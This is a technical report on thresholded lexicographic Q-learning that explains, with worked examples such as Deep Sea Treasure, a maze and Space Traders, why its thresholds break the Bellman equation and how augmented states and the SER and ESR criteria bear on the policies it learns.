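# Why thresholded lexicographic Q-learning fails when transitions are random, and what later algorithms guarantee

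## Ranked objectives, thresholds and Q-learning with several values

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ) is a reinforcement learning method for tasks with several objectives in a fixed order of importance. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In TLQ, every objective except the last has a threshold, above which further gains do not count. A less important objective decides only between options that tie on all the more important ones. For instance, a delivery robot might have to arrive undamaged on at least 90% of its trips, and should take the fastest route that achieves this. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, built the method on Q-learning, a standard algorithm for a single reward.

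### One reward

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has finite sets of states and actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and gives a reward r. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor γ between 0 and 1. In tasks that are sure to end, γ can equal 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy draws the action at random with set probabilities. The agent's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

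Let Q(s, a) stand for the expected return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Q-learning solves the equation without knowing the probabilities. The agent takes action a in s, sees the reward r and the next state s′, looks up the best value in s′ and moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new evidence:

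Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The fraction α, called the learning rate, shrinks towards zero so that the estimates settle. After learning, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state.

The agent can safely decide state by state here because returns add up. Any reward it collected on its way to s is the same for every continuation from s, so that reward cannot change which continuation is best, and the agent can ignore how it got there. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, stress that the Bellman equation relies on this additivity. They also restate the classic theorem that an infinite-horizon MDP with one additive reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

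### Several rewards and the thresholded ordering

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is an MDP in which each step returns a vector of rewards, one per objective. The value of a policy is therefore also a vector, so two policies cannot always be ranked. For example, one may be safer and the other faster. A policy is Pareto-dominated if another is better on at least one objective and worse on none. Discarding dominated policies usually leaves many candidates, and choosing among them requires a further rule about what the user wants.

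Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) is one such rule. For two objectives and a threshold T on the more important one, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, give a definition that amounts to the following. The vector u = (u₁, u₂) ranks above v = (v₁, v₂) if one of these holds:

- min(u₁, T) > min(v₁, T);
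- min(u₁, T) = min(v₁, T) and u₂ > v₂;
- min(u₁, T) = min(v₁, T), u₂ = v₂ and u₁ > v₁.

The last line breaks ties using the unclipped first objective, which keeps the ordering from choosing a Pareto-dominated vector when two options are equal after clipping. Here are four invented routes for the delivery robot, with T = 0.9.

| Route | Share of trips undamaged | Minus minutes | First value after clipping |
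|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | −30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.94 | −26 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.92 | −26 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.80 | −6 | 0.80 |

Route D is eliminated first, although it is by far the fastest. A, B and C tie at 0.90, so they are compared on time, and A is eliminated because it is slower. B and C take equally long, and B wins the tie-break because it has a higher share of undamaged trips. Ordinary lexicographic ordering, which has no threshold, would have picked A because it gives five more safe trips in a hundred. If the user raises T to 1, no route reaches it, so clipping changes nothing and TLO also picks A. TLO therefore always selects a route, and when none reaches the threshold, it selects the one that comes closest.

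*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines the ordering for any number K of objectives, with thresholds on all but the last. This ordering has no final tie-break, so it would treat B and C as equal. *gTLO* (2022), a deep-learning extension, gets the same structure by setting the last threshold to infinity.

### Reasons to prefer thresholds to a weighted sum

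The obvious alternative is to multiply each objective by a weight and add the results. This turns the MOMDP back into an ordinary MDP, so any single-reward algorithm can be used, but someone has to choose the weights. Tercan and Prabhu give money, time and carbon emissions as typical objectives with no common unit, and Roijers and colleagues observe that setting weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which people often find much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. Users are more likely to know what threshold they need, such as the minimum level of safety for a robot. Li and Czarnecki (2018) adopted thresholds for this kind of reason in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They believe human drivers do something similar, securing safety before they think about traffic rules or comfort.

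There is also a mathematical reason, which is that some policies, such as Route B, are not the best under any weighting. Let each route's score be w times its share of undamaged trips, minus its minutes. Route A beats B when w is above 80, because 0.05w then exceeds A's four extra minutes. Route D beats B when w is below about 143. Every w falls in at least one of these ranges, so no weighted sum selects B (own arithmetic).

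The problem appears even in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine trades travel time against the value of ten treasures at different distances. Vamplew and colleagues note that a weighted sum can find only the nearest and farthest treasures. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) state in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* that weighted sums miss deterministic policies whose expected returns lie in concave stretches of the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Weighted sums can also fail when the agent is allowed to randomise. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple problem with thresholds on accumulated rewards in which no weighted combination induces the desired optimal policy.

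Tercan and Prabhu concede that weights keep one large advantage. If a suitable weighting exists and is easy to find, any single-objective algorithm can be used and learning can go very well. TLO needs its own algorithm. It also does not fit neatly into the usual framework, in which a utility function turns each vector into a number. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no such function represents a pure lexicographic ordering, and that one for TLO has to be discontinuous and needs assumptions about the range of each objective. This matters little for choosing actions, since the agent only has to compare vectors.

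### The algorithm and its variants

Gábor and colleagues motivated their algorithm with the example of a donkey between two plates of food. While the donkey eats from one plate, a thief may empty the other, but if it guards both, it starves. As a compromise, the donkey should eat at least a critical amount on average and, subject to that, lose as few dishes as possible. The agent keeps one table of values per objective, and the tables for thresholded objectives hold clipped values, written Q̂ᵢ here. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the agent proceeds as follows.

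1. All actions in s′ start out as acceptable.
2. For the first objective, the agent takes the highest Q̂₁ among the acceptable actions in s′, adds the reward just received, and clips the sum at the threshold. The target is min(T₁, r₁ + γ · max Q̂₁(s′, a′)), and Q̂₁(s, a) moves a fraction α towards it.
3. The agent keeps only the actions in s′ that share the highest Q̂₁. Clipping makes such ties common, because every action good enough for the first objective has the same value T₁.
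4. It repeats the update and the filtering for the next objective, using only the surviving actions. The last objective has no threshold, so its update has no clipping.

When the agent acts, it filters the actions of its current state in the same way and takes the remaining action with the highest value on the last objective, apart from occasional random moves to explore. The filter matters just as much in the update. Gábor and colleagues warn against taking the second objective's maximum over all actions, because this would count the value of actions that the first objective forbids.

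The clipped update is an approximation even when its values are exact. If T = 5 and an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 10 or a state worth 2 on the first objective, with no immediate reward, its expected value is 6, which meets the threshold. But the table stores the clipped values 5 and 2, which average 3.5, so the action appears to fall short (own arithmetic). Clipping removes the better state's surplus, which would have offset the other state's shortfall. For non-negative rewards, Gábor and colleagues show that their recursion gives a lower bound on the true clipped value, and they accept that it may lose the optimal solutions. Their theorem on the existence of optimal policies therefore applies to the problem as the recursion restates it, and the convergence argument they sketch for lexicographic learning does not extend the theorem to the original problem. Their experiments,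 on tic-tac-toe, used a lexicographic ordering (win or draw first, then finish quickly) and did not test a threshold that some policies exceed.

Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. A policy that meets the threshold from every state also meets it on average over the starting states, but the converse does not hold, so the recursion imposes a stricter condition than necessary and generally produces a feasible but suboptimal policy. On randomly generated problems, he found its results acceptable, though less stable than those of a weighted sum. He notes that this comparison is a little unfair to the method, because the tests limited costs, whereas Gábor and colleagues had designed it for minimum gains.

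Li and Czarnecki removed the clipping from the learned values. In their variant, Qᵢ estimates the ordinary return for objective i, and the only change to the Q-learning update is that the maximum is taken over actions acceptable to the more important objectives. The same restriction applies when the agent chooses an action. Once the values for the higher objectives have settled, learning objective i is ordinary Q-learning with fewer actions in each state. Removing the clipping avoids the downward bias, which is worse when learning from samples because each sampled outcome is clipped before any averaging. Li and Czarnecki also redefined an acceptable action as one whose value is within a tolerance τ of the best value in that state, so the user no longer sets a threshold for the total return.

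They gave up the fixed level because it can produce bad policies even when the agent knows the true best achievable value of every action. That value assumes that the agent goes on to do its best for the objective. If the agent accepts any action at or above the threshold, it may again choose one that is merely good enough at the next state, and so lose the margin on which its earlier choice depended. Li and Czarnecki warn that policies chosen in this way "can be arbitrarily bad", even where some policy meets the threshold from every state. This does not contradict the cautious picture in Gábor and Geibel, where the clipped recursion undervalues actions. Exact values with a fixed cut-off instead overstate what the agent will achieve, because it will not follow the continuation they are based on.

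The literature contains two more forms of the update. *gTLO* describes one that treats each objective as if it were the only one, using the maximum over all actions. In the pseudocode of the 2024 preprint by Ding and colleagues, TLO instead picks a single best action in the next state, and all components of the value vector update towards that action's values. The vector then describes one course of behaviour, whereas the other forms may combine the safety of one continuation with the speed of another.

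| Form | Values in the table | Next action assumed in the update | Where the threshold acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gábor and colleagues | clipped | best for the objective among surviving actions | in the update and in the choice of action |
| Li and Czarnecki | unclipped | best for the objective among surviving actions | only in the filter, as a tolerance |
| *gTLO* | unclipped | best for the objective among all actions | only in the choice of action |
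| Ding and colleagues | unclipped | the one action that TLO ranks first | only in the choice of action |

### Why a threshold on a total breaks the Bellman equation

None of these variants restores the property that made Q-learning safe for one reward. A threshold applies to the total over the episode, including what the agent has already collected. Suppose a robot must gather at least 10 parcels on a round and, given that, should finish as early as possible. At a junction, it can take a short loop that brings 6 more parcels in 5 minutes or a long loop that brings 9 more in 15 minutes. If it arrives with 4 parcels, it should take the short loop, which completes the 10. If it arrives with 2, it should take the long loop, because the short one would leave it at 8 (own arithmetic).

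So the best continuation from the same state depends on how the agent reached it. A table with one entry per state and action cannot represent both choices. Worse, a robot that compares only future parcels with the threshold gets 6 and 9, both below 10, and takes the long loop every time. With a plain sum, the parcels already on board would have raised both options equally and not changed their order. With min(T, past + future), the same addition can bring one option up to the threshold and leave the other below it, or bring both past it and make them equal.

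As Roijers and colleagues put it, the utility of the whole is no longer the sum of the utilities of the parts, so methods that rely on the Bellman equation lose their justification. Tercan and Prabhu likewise conclude that the optimality equation does not hold for TLQ under thresholds, and that Q-learning's guarantee does not carry over. Including the agent's running total in the state (an augmented state) removes part of the difficulty, but this makes the table larger. How much it helps depends on what the threshold applies to.

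### Averaging before or after the threshold

When outcomes vary by chance, "at least 90%" can refer to a long-run average or to each single episode. Multi-objective reinforcement learning has a name for each reading. With f for the user's utility function, π for the policy and s₀ for the starting state, Ding and colleagues define them in essence as:

Scalarised expected return (SER): f( E[ Σ γᵏ rₖ | π, s₀ ] )

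Expected scalarised return (ESR): E[ f( Σ γᵏ rₖ ) | π, s₀ ]

SER averages the reward vector over episodes and then applies the preference to the average, while ESR applies the preference to each episode's return and then averages the results. (Vamplew and colleagues swap the labels on the two formulas, although their verbal descriptions are correct.) The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, because a linear function commutes with the expectation (*AETDICE*, 2026), but with a threshold it can reverse which policy is preferred.

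In the four-route example, a single trip ends either undamaged or damaged, so its first component is 1 or 0, and route B's 0.94 is an average over many trips. ESR needs a utility for each trip, so suppose the utility is minus the minutes, with a further penalty of 1,000 if the first component is below 0.9. Under SER, the averages of A and B both meet the threshold, so their utilities are −30 and −26, and B is better. Under ESR, every damaged trip incurs the penalty, so route A scores −30 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −40, route B scores −26 − 0.06 × 1,000 = −86, and A is better. Changing the penalty would not make B the best of the four routes under ESR, because with outcomes of 1 or 0 the ESR score is a weighted sum of safety and time with the penalty as the weight, and no weight selects B (own arithmetic).

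The right criterion depends on the use. Ding and colleagues give the example of a patient choosing a treatment. ESR suits this patient, who will go through the treatment once and has little interest in the average outcome across patients. SER suits a commuter who wants to spend less time travelling over the year and can accept a rare day with an accident on the road. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) also describes SER as natural when someone runs the same policy many times and cares mainly about aggregate performance. According to Vamplew and colleagues, most work in the field has aimed at SER, often without saying so. When the environment and the policy are both deterministic, every episode is identical and the two criteria agree. The field tested mostly on deterministic problems, which helps explain why the distinction went unremarked for so long.

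SER also adds a second way for the Bellman equation to fail, unrelated to the agent's own past. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be sent down a smooth road or a rough one, and must arrive undamaged in 90% of all trips. On the rough road, it arrives undamaged 80% of the time if it drives fast and 95% of the time if it drives slowly. If the smooth road is perfectly safe, driving fast on the rough road gives an overall rate of 90%, so the robot should drive fast. If the smooth road is only 90% safe, driving fast on the rough road lowers the overall rate to 85%, so the robot should drive slowly (own arithmetic). The right choice on the rough road therefore depends on how safe the smooth road is, even though the robot is not on it. Ding and colleagues describe the general requirement that, to choose correctly on one trajectory, the agent must account for the returns and probabilities of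 all the others. Q-learning chooses from the values at the current state, and a record of the current episode does not supply this missing information.

### The intended policy

This report judges algorithms against the intended policy, which is the policy whose expected returns from the start of the episode rank first under the user's ordering. This is the SER reading. The intended policy is deterministic unless stated otherwise, and Vamplew and colleagues call the search for it SER-deterministic optimisation. In the four-route example, the intended policy is B.

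Restricting the target to deterministic policies rules out some better random ones. A robot that randomly takes route A on 53% of its trips and route D on the rest arrives undamaged 90% of the time and needs about 19 minutes on average, against 26 for B (own arithmetic). The restriction is still fair to TLQ, whose final policy has one fixed action per state, and it suits users who dislike wide swings between episodes. For example, Vamplew and colleagues mention a fishing company that might get its best average catch by alternating between trips that overflow its storage and trips that catch too little for its customers.

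Judging the intended policy over the whole journey, from the start of the episode, is also a choice. Tercan and Prabhu define an optimal policy as one that the ordering ranks at least as high as any other from every state. With one reward, such a policy always exists. With thresholds on expected totals, it may not, because driving slowly on the rough road may be best when that road is judged by itself, while driving fast on it may be best for the whole journey.

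## Failures that need no random transitions

TLQ can miss the intended policy even when each action in a given state has only one possible next state. One cause is the dependence on past rewards shown in the parcel round example. Random rewards along a fixed route and goals that give a reward only on arrival cause other failures. Small test problems isolate each cause, which makes clear what random transitions add.

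### Time already spent in Deep Sea Treasure

In Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. Each step gives a reward of −1 on the time objective, and the episode ends when the submarine finds a treasure. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) explains that the moves are deterministic and that the treasure reward is zero until the last step. Treasures range in value from 1 for the nearest, which is one step away, to 124 for the farthest, which is 19 steps away.

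Vamplew and colleagues put a threshold of −16 on the time reward and left treasure as the objective to maximise. The intended policy then collects the treasure worth 50, which takes 14 steps. When the submarine has used 13 steps and is directly above this treasure, it should move down. But the treasure worth 124 is only six steps away, and an agent that compares only future rewards with the threshold compares a future time reward of −6 with −16 and finds the threshold met. It moves right and arrives after 19 steps, three more than the threshold allows.

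The agent finally learns a different policy, because the effects of this mistake spread back to earlier squares. From any square within 16 steps of the 124 treasure, the agent prefers to go there. The starting square is 19 steps away, so from the first few squares that trip looks too slow, and every route into deeper water leads to that same trip (own arithmetic). The agent therefore settles for one of the treasures closest to the start, which it reaches well within the time limit but which is worth almost nothing.

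The cure is the augmented state, which adds to the environment's state the running total

P = Σ over i < t of γⁱ rᵢ

at step t. Vamplew and colleagues credit the term to Geibel. When choosing an action, the agent adds P to each action's value before it applies the threshold. Above the 50 treasure, P is −13 on time, so moving down gives −14, which passes, and heading for the 124 gives −19, which fails.

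Vamplew and colleagues ran the agent 20 times with the running total and 20 times without it, each for 10,000 learning episodes. With the running total, the agent converged to a policy that reaches the 50 treasure in 14 steps. Without it, the agent did very poorly on treasure.

Deep Sea Treasure does not need a larger table. Once the agent follows a fixed policy, it always reaches a given square with the same P, so one entry per square and action is enough, provided that the agent adds P when it chooses. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) lists deterministic environments as one such special case. Another is a task in which rewards come only on the final step, because P is then zero at every decision. This is why a threshold on treasure causes less trouble than a threshold on time in the same grid.

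### A random reward before the choice

The second problem, also from Vamplew and colleagues, has two steps. Every action in the starting state s₀ leads to s₁ and gives a reward of either 1 or 3 on the first objective, with equal probability, and 0 on the second. In s₁, the agent chooses one of five actions, A to E, each of which ends the episode with a fixed pair of rewards. The threshold on the first objective's total is 4.4. Action C gives (2.5, 6). The rewards below for three other actions are this report's own calculations from the averages that Vamplew and colleagues report for whole policies.

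| Action in s₁ | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| A | above 1.4, at most 1.8 | 10 |
| C | 2.5 | 6 |
| D | at least 3.0, below 3.4 | 5 |
| E | at least 3.4, below 3.8 | 0 |

Under ESR, each episode has to reach 4.4 by itself. After a first reward of 1, the agent needs another 3.4, and only E provides it. After a first reward of 3, it needs 1.4, which every action provides, so it takes A, the best action for the second objective. Half the episodes end with E and half with A, and the average is (4.6, 5).

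Under SER, only the average total has to reach 4.4. The first reward averages 2, so A and B fall short and C just passes, with 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. Of the three actions that pass, C is best on the second objective. Always taking C gives (4.5, 6), which Vamplew and colleagues identify as the best deterministic policy. The total is only 3.5 in half the episodes (own arithmetic), but the policy still meets the SER threshold because its average is above 4.4.

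An agent that may randomise can do better still. If it takes A and D with equal probability, it averages (4.4, 7.5), which is exactly at the threshold and 1.5 above C on the second objective. It can get the same average without randomising by taking A after a first reward of 1 and D after a first reward of 3 (own arithmetic). C is therefore the best choice only among policies that always take the same action in s₁, which is what "deterministic" means for the intended policy.

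The two criteria differ by more than the pairs (4.6, 5) and (4.5, 6) show. Always taking D averages at least 5.0 on the first objective and 5 on the second, so the ESR policy is Pareto-dominated in average returns (own arithmetic). That domination doesn't matter to a user who wants every episode to reach 4.4, because D misses the threshold whenever the first reward is 1.

### Actual or expected rewards in the running total

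An agent that adds up its actual rewards arrives in s₁ with a total of 1 or 3, treats these as different states, and learns the ESR policy. Actual rewards are the right ingredient for ESR in general. *AETDICE* contains a short proof for episodes of fixed length, with the time step also included in the state. If f is the utility of a whole episode, let the agent receive

f(P + r) − f(P)

at each step in place of r, with f(r) on the first step. When these changes are added up over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and f(total return) remains. The new rewards are additive and depend only on the augmented state and the action, so ESR becomes an ordinary problem with a single reward. The paper assumes a smooth f, but the cancellation also holds for one that jumps at a threshold (own arithmetic).

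However, even if the original problem has finitely many states, P can usually take a continuum of values, so a table has to group them into bins. Vamplew and colleagues used three bins in the two-step problem.

For SER, they proposed a different running total. The agent estimates the average reward for each action in each state and adds up these estimates along its path. In s₁, the total is then always 2, whatever reward the agent has just received. Every episode passes through s₁, so adding 2 to the value of each action gives its average return over whole episodes. The agent can therefore apply the threshold to the average return, as SER requires, and it chooses C.

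Vamplew and colleagues tested both agents in 20 runs of 1,000 learning episodes, each followed by 200 episodes with learning and exploration switched off. The agent with actual rewards learned to take E after a reward of 1 and A after a reward of 3, so every episode met the threshold. The agent with expected rewards learned to take C every time in 19 of the 20 runs. In two runs, the average over the 200 test episodes fell below 4.4, but only because low first rewards happened to be common in those tests.

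In the remaining run, the agent always chose D. Its first rewards during learning had averaged 1.891 instead of 2, so it estimated C at 1.891 + 2.5 = 4.391, which is 0.009 below the threshold (own arithmetic). It therefore rejected C for D, the next best action, and lost 1 on the second objective. The method is correct for this problem once the estimates are accurate, but C's true value is only 0.1 above the threshold, and an error slightly larger than that changed the policy.

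Augmented states also have a practical drawback that Vamplew and Foale say the field had overlooked. An agent trained on a single reward no longer needs to observe that reward after training if its environment doesn't change. An agent whose choices depend on P must keep observing its rewards even after it stops learning. This is no problem in a video game, but a robot may have trained with thermal cameras or motion-capture sensors that measured its rewards, and these may be missing or too expensive where it is later used.

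A learned model of the rewards can replace the missing signal. For SER, the agent needs such a model anyway, because P consists of expected rewards. For ESR, the substitution can do harm. In an example by Vamplew and Foale, the utility of an episode is the smaller of its two objectives. One action in the starting state gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses one objective to increase by 4. With real rewards, it chooses the objective still at zero and gets a utility of 4 every time. With a reward model, the estimate is (2, 2) in both cases, so the agent chooses the wrong objective half the time and its average utility is 2. It would now do better with another first action, which always leads to (3, 3) and a utility of 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise training with the reward model from the start if the real rewards will be unavailable later.

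### A goal that pays only on arrival

Tercan and Prabhu found a failure that does not depend on forgotten rewards. In their maze, the goal lies two squares above the start, with a bad tile in between. The direct route takes two steps and incurs a penalty of 5 on the second objective, while the route around the tile takes four steps and incurs no penalty. The first objective gives a reward of R for reaching the goal and zero everywhere else. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. All transitions and rewards are deterministic. Tercan and Prabhu want the agent to take the longer route because it reaches the goal and avoids the bad tile.

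With discounting, for example with R = 100 and γ = 0.9, the last step into the goal is worth 100, the first step of the direct route 90, and the first step of the detour 72.9 (own arithmetic). Only the last step can reach the threshold, so at every earlier step the agent prefers the action with the highest value on the first objective. It therefore takes the shortest route, across the bad tile, and the second objective never affects its choice.

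If the threshold is 100, this is also the correct choice under the ordering for whole policies, since both routes fall short and the direct one comes closer. A fairer test uses a threshold of 72.9, which both routes reach. The clipped algorithm of Gábor and colleagues still fails, because it stores 72.9 for the last step and discounting puts the value of every earlier action below the threshold. At the start, the direct route has a value of 65.6 and the way round has a value of 53.1 (own arithmetic). Lowering the threshold further does not help, because the clipped values fall with it.

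If the values in the table are not clipped, a threshold of 72.9 allows the way round, but it also allows the agent to waste time. Walking into the wall at the start is worth 81 on the first objective, because its value is calculated as if the agent then dashed across the bad tile, which it never does. Walking into the wall incurs no penalty on the second objective, so it ties there with the first step of the way round. If the agent breaks the tie by the unclipped first objective, it prefers 81 to 72.9 and walks into the wall forever (own arithmetic).

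Without discounting, delay has no effect on value. From every square, the agent can still reach the goal later, so every action is worth R and meets the threshold. The choice of action then depends only on the second objective, where pacing up and down on good tiles scores as well as taking the way round to the goal. The agent may therefore never arrive, in which case it gets 0 on both objectives, while the way round gives R on the first and 0 on the second (own arithmetic). So TLQ can end with a Pareto-dominated policy even in a deterministic environment.

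Replacing the fixed level with a tolerance, as Li and Czarnecki did, does not solve the problem either. In the corner next to the goal, the agent must prefer the final step, worth 100, to walking into the wall, worth 90, so the tolerance must be below 10. At the start, the agent must accept the way round, worth 72.9, although the direct route is worth 90, so the tolerance must be at least 17.1 (own arithmetic). Tercan and Prabhu show that the two requirements are compatible only if γ is below about 0.62, but γ is usually set close to 1. Giving a reward of −1 for every step outside the goal, instead of R on arrival, leaves the same conflict. Li and Czarnecki had warned that their algorithm suits only problems where small local imperfections are acceptable, and in the maze the agent can repeat a small imperfection at every step.

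The trouble persists in a longer maze, even if something drives the agent to finish. Four rows of bad tiles lie between the start and the goal, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. Tiles in the first and last rows carry a penalty of 5, and those in the two middle rows carry a penalty of 4. An agent with time for two detours should avoid the first and last rows and cross the middle two. However, a fixed threshold low enough to allow the first detour also allows all later ones, because values rise as the goal gets nearer. The agent therefore avoids all four rows and takes more time than it has. A tolerance also fails, because the last detour causes the largest loss in discounted value, so any tolerance that allows it also allows the earlier ones. Neither rule depends on how many other detours the agent has made or will make.

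Tercan and Prabhu also tried to repair the algorithm itself. They first updated each value using the action that the agent actually takes next, as in the standard algorithm SARSA, but the policy oscillated constantly. They then updated the first objective's values using the action that the second objective would choose among the acceptable ones. These values no longer count on a later dash to the goal that the agent won't make, but the policy now cycles. Once walking into the wall becomes acceptable, its value starts to depend on itself and shrinks with every update until it falls below the threshold. The agent then goes back to moving towards the goal, the value of walking into the wall recovers, and the cycle repeats. A buffer around the threshold can keep these swings from changing the policy, but the quality of that policy then depends on the initial values.

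### Which combinations of objectives fail

Tercan and Prabhu used such cases to classify objectives. An objective is constrained if it has a threshold and unconstrained otherwise. A terminating objective gives a higher discounted return to episodes that end within the time available than to those that don't, which gives the agent an incentive to finish. An endpoint objective gives rewards only in terminal states, while a path objective gives them in at least one other state. An objective can belong to several classes. For example, reaching the goal of the maze is a constrained, terminating endpoint objective.

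They summarise the evidence on TLQ as follows.

| Constrained objective | Unconstrained objective | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| endpoint | terminating | Deep Sea Treasure, threshold on treasure | works |
| endpoint, not terminating | not specified | Li and Czarnecki's driving task | works |
| path | not specified | constraints on rewards along the way | fails |
| endpoint, terminating | not terminating | the maze | fails |

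The classification explains why years of tests on Deep Sea Treasure did not reveal the maze problem. When the threshold is on treasure, time is the unconstrained objective and each extra step is penalized, so an agent whose actions tie on treasure still finishes quickly. The objective of avoiding bad tiles gives the agent no such incentive to finish.

Tercan and Prabhu state the failure on the maze as a numbered proposition, that TLQ "does not work" for a terminating endpoint constraint with a non-terminating second objective. They support it with a demonstration on the maze and give no general proof. The proposition is too strong as worded, because if the shortest route to the goal has no bad tiles, the discounted algorithm takes it and satisfies both objectives (own arithmetic). The maze shows only that TLQ is unreliable for this combination. Tercan and Prabhu acknowledge that the successes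 in the table are equally limited, because each comes from a single case study. TLQ is also unreliable for the class in the first row, since it failed on a fruit-picking task from that class, with six objectives, in a later test of their projection algorithm.

### What an augmented state can repair

Keeping a running total of the rewards actually received fixes the failure in Deep Sea Treasure. More generally, it works for a single threshold on rewards received along the way when nothing is random. Tercan and Prabhu give a construction of this kind for a driver with a fixed toll budget. The state is the current city and the money left. The reward is zero until the journey ends. The driver then receives the pleasure of the destination if the driver stayed within budget, or a penalty proportional to the overspending if not. They prove that this single reward ranks journeys in the same order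 as the original pair of objectives. With several thresholds, the agent must first find out how many it can meet together, and they note that it is hard to tell an impossible combination from one that is slow to learn.

In the two-step problem with a random first reward, running totals of actual rewards give the ESR policy, and running totals of expected rewards give the best deterministic SER policy. Neither kind of total solves the original maze, because the first objective gives no reward before the goal. P stays at zero until the agent arrives, so the augmented state contains no more information than the agent's square.

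The failure in the maze can be fixed if the user restates the goal as a time limit, with a reward of −1 per step and a threshold of −4. P then counts the steps taken. Waiting even once at the start leaves too little time for the way round, so the agent can learn that waiting leads either to the bad tile or to a missed deadline (own arithmetic). But this changes what the user is asking for, and a user who only wants the agent to arrive eventually has no natural time limit to set.

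The repair for SER also depends on every episode passing through s₁. This always holds in the two-step problem, but random transitions can break it, as in the example of the smooth and rough roads.

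## Space Traders: the failure under random transitions

Space Traders is as small as the two-step problem, but some of its episodes end before the second decision. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) introduced the problem in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* and worked out by hand that TLQ settles on a Pareto-dominated policy even if its value estimates are exact. They added training runs in their later journal paper.

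### Two legs and nine policies

The agent flies from its home planet A to planet B with a shipment and then returns to A with the payment. On each leg, it chooses one of three routes. Indirect is slow but always succeeds. Direct is shorter, but pirates stop the ship 10% of the time. Teleport takes no time and fails 15% of the time. A failure on either leg ends the episode.

The first objective gives a reward of 1 for arriving back at A and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is the probability of completing the round trip. The second objective gives a reward of minus the time taken.

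| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 1.0 | 12 | – | (0, −12) |
| A to B | Direct | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | (0, −5.5) |
| A to B | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| B to A | Indirect | 1.0 | 10 | – | (1, −10) |
| B to A | Direct | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | (0.9, −7.9) |
| B to A | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | (0.85, 0) |

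Three routes on each of two legs make nine deterministic policies. Each has a two-letter name, with the outward route first, so DI means Direct to B and Indirect back. (A single T still stands for the threshold.)

| Policy | Chance of completing the trip | Minus average time | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1 | −22 | – |
| ID | 0.9 | −19.9 | DI |
| IT | 0.85 | −12 | TI |
| DI | 0.9 | −14.5 | – |
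| DD | 0.81 | −12.61 | TI |
| DT | 0.765 | −5.5 | – |
| TI | 0.85 | −8.5 | – |
| TD | 0.765 | −6.715 | DT |
| TT | 0.7225 | 0 | – |

The user wants the fastest trip that has at least a 0.88 chance of success. Only II, ID and DI qualify, and DI is the fastest, so DI is the intended policy. A weighted sum of the objectives cannot find DI because DI lies in a concave region of the Pareto front. An agent that randomises between TI and II could beat DI on both objectives, but DI is the best deterministic policy.

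DI is faster than ID even among successful trips, which take 6 + 10 = 16 units under DI and 12 + 8 = 20 under ID (own arithmetic). The average times also include failed trips, and a DI trip that fails on the way out lasts only 1 unit.

### How TLQ arrives at ID

The values at B settle first, because every action there ends the episode. With enough experience, they approach the average rewards in the first table. Before applying the threshold, the agent adds its running total for the first objective to its value for that objective. This total is 0 whichever route the agent took to B, because the only reward for success comes at the end of the episode.

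The agent therefore compares 1, 0.9 and 0.85 with the threshold of 0.88. Teleport falls below it. Indirect and Direct both pass and tie after clipping, so the agent chooses Direct because it takes less time.

The values at A now assume that the agent will fly Direct from B:

- Indirect: (0.9, −19.9)
- Direct: (0.81, −12.61)
- Teleport: (0.765, −6.715)

Only Indirect passes the threshold, so the agent ends up with the policy ID. This policy completes the trip exactly as often as DI but takes 5.4 units longer on average.

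In effect, the user has allowed a 12% risk of failure for the whole trip. At B, the agent flies Direct, which uses 10 percentage points of this allowance, as if the outward leg had used none of it. Only 2 points are left at A, so the agent has to take the safe route there. Compared with II, flying Direct on either leg lowers the chance of success by 10 points, but it saves 7.5 units of time on the outward leg and only 2.1 on the return leg, where TLQ takes the risk (own arithmetic).

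The value 0.88 is not an unlucky choice. Repeating the calculation for other thresholds gives the following (own arithmetic).

| Threshold | Intended policy | Policy that TLQ learns |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.9, up to 1 | II | II |
| above 0.85, up to 0.9 | DI | ID |
| above 0.765, up to 0.85 | TI | IT |
| above 0.7225, up to 0.765 | DT | DT |
| 0.7225 or lower | TT | TT |

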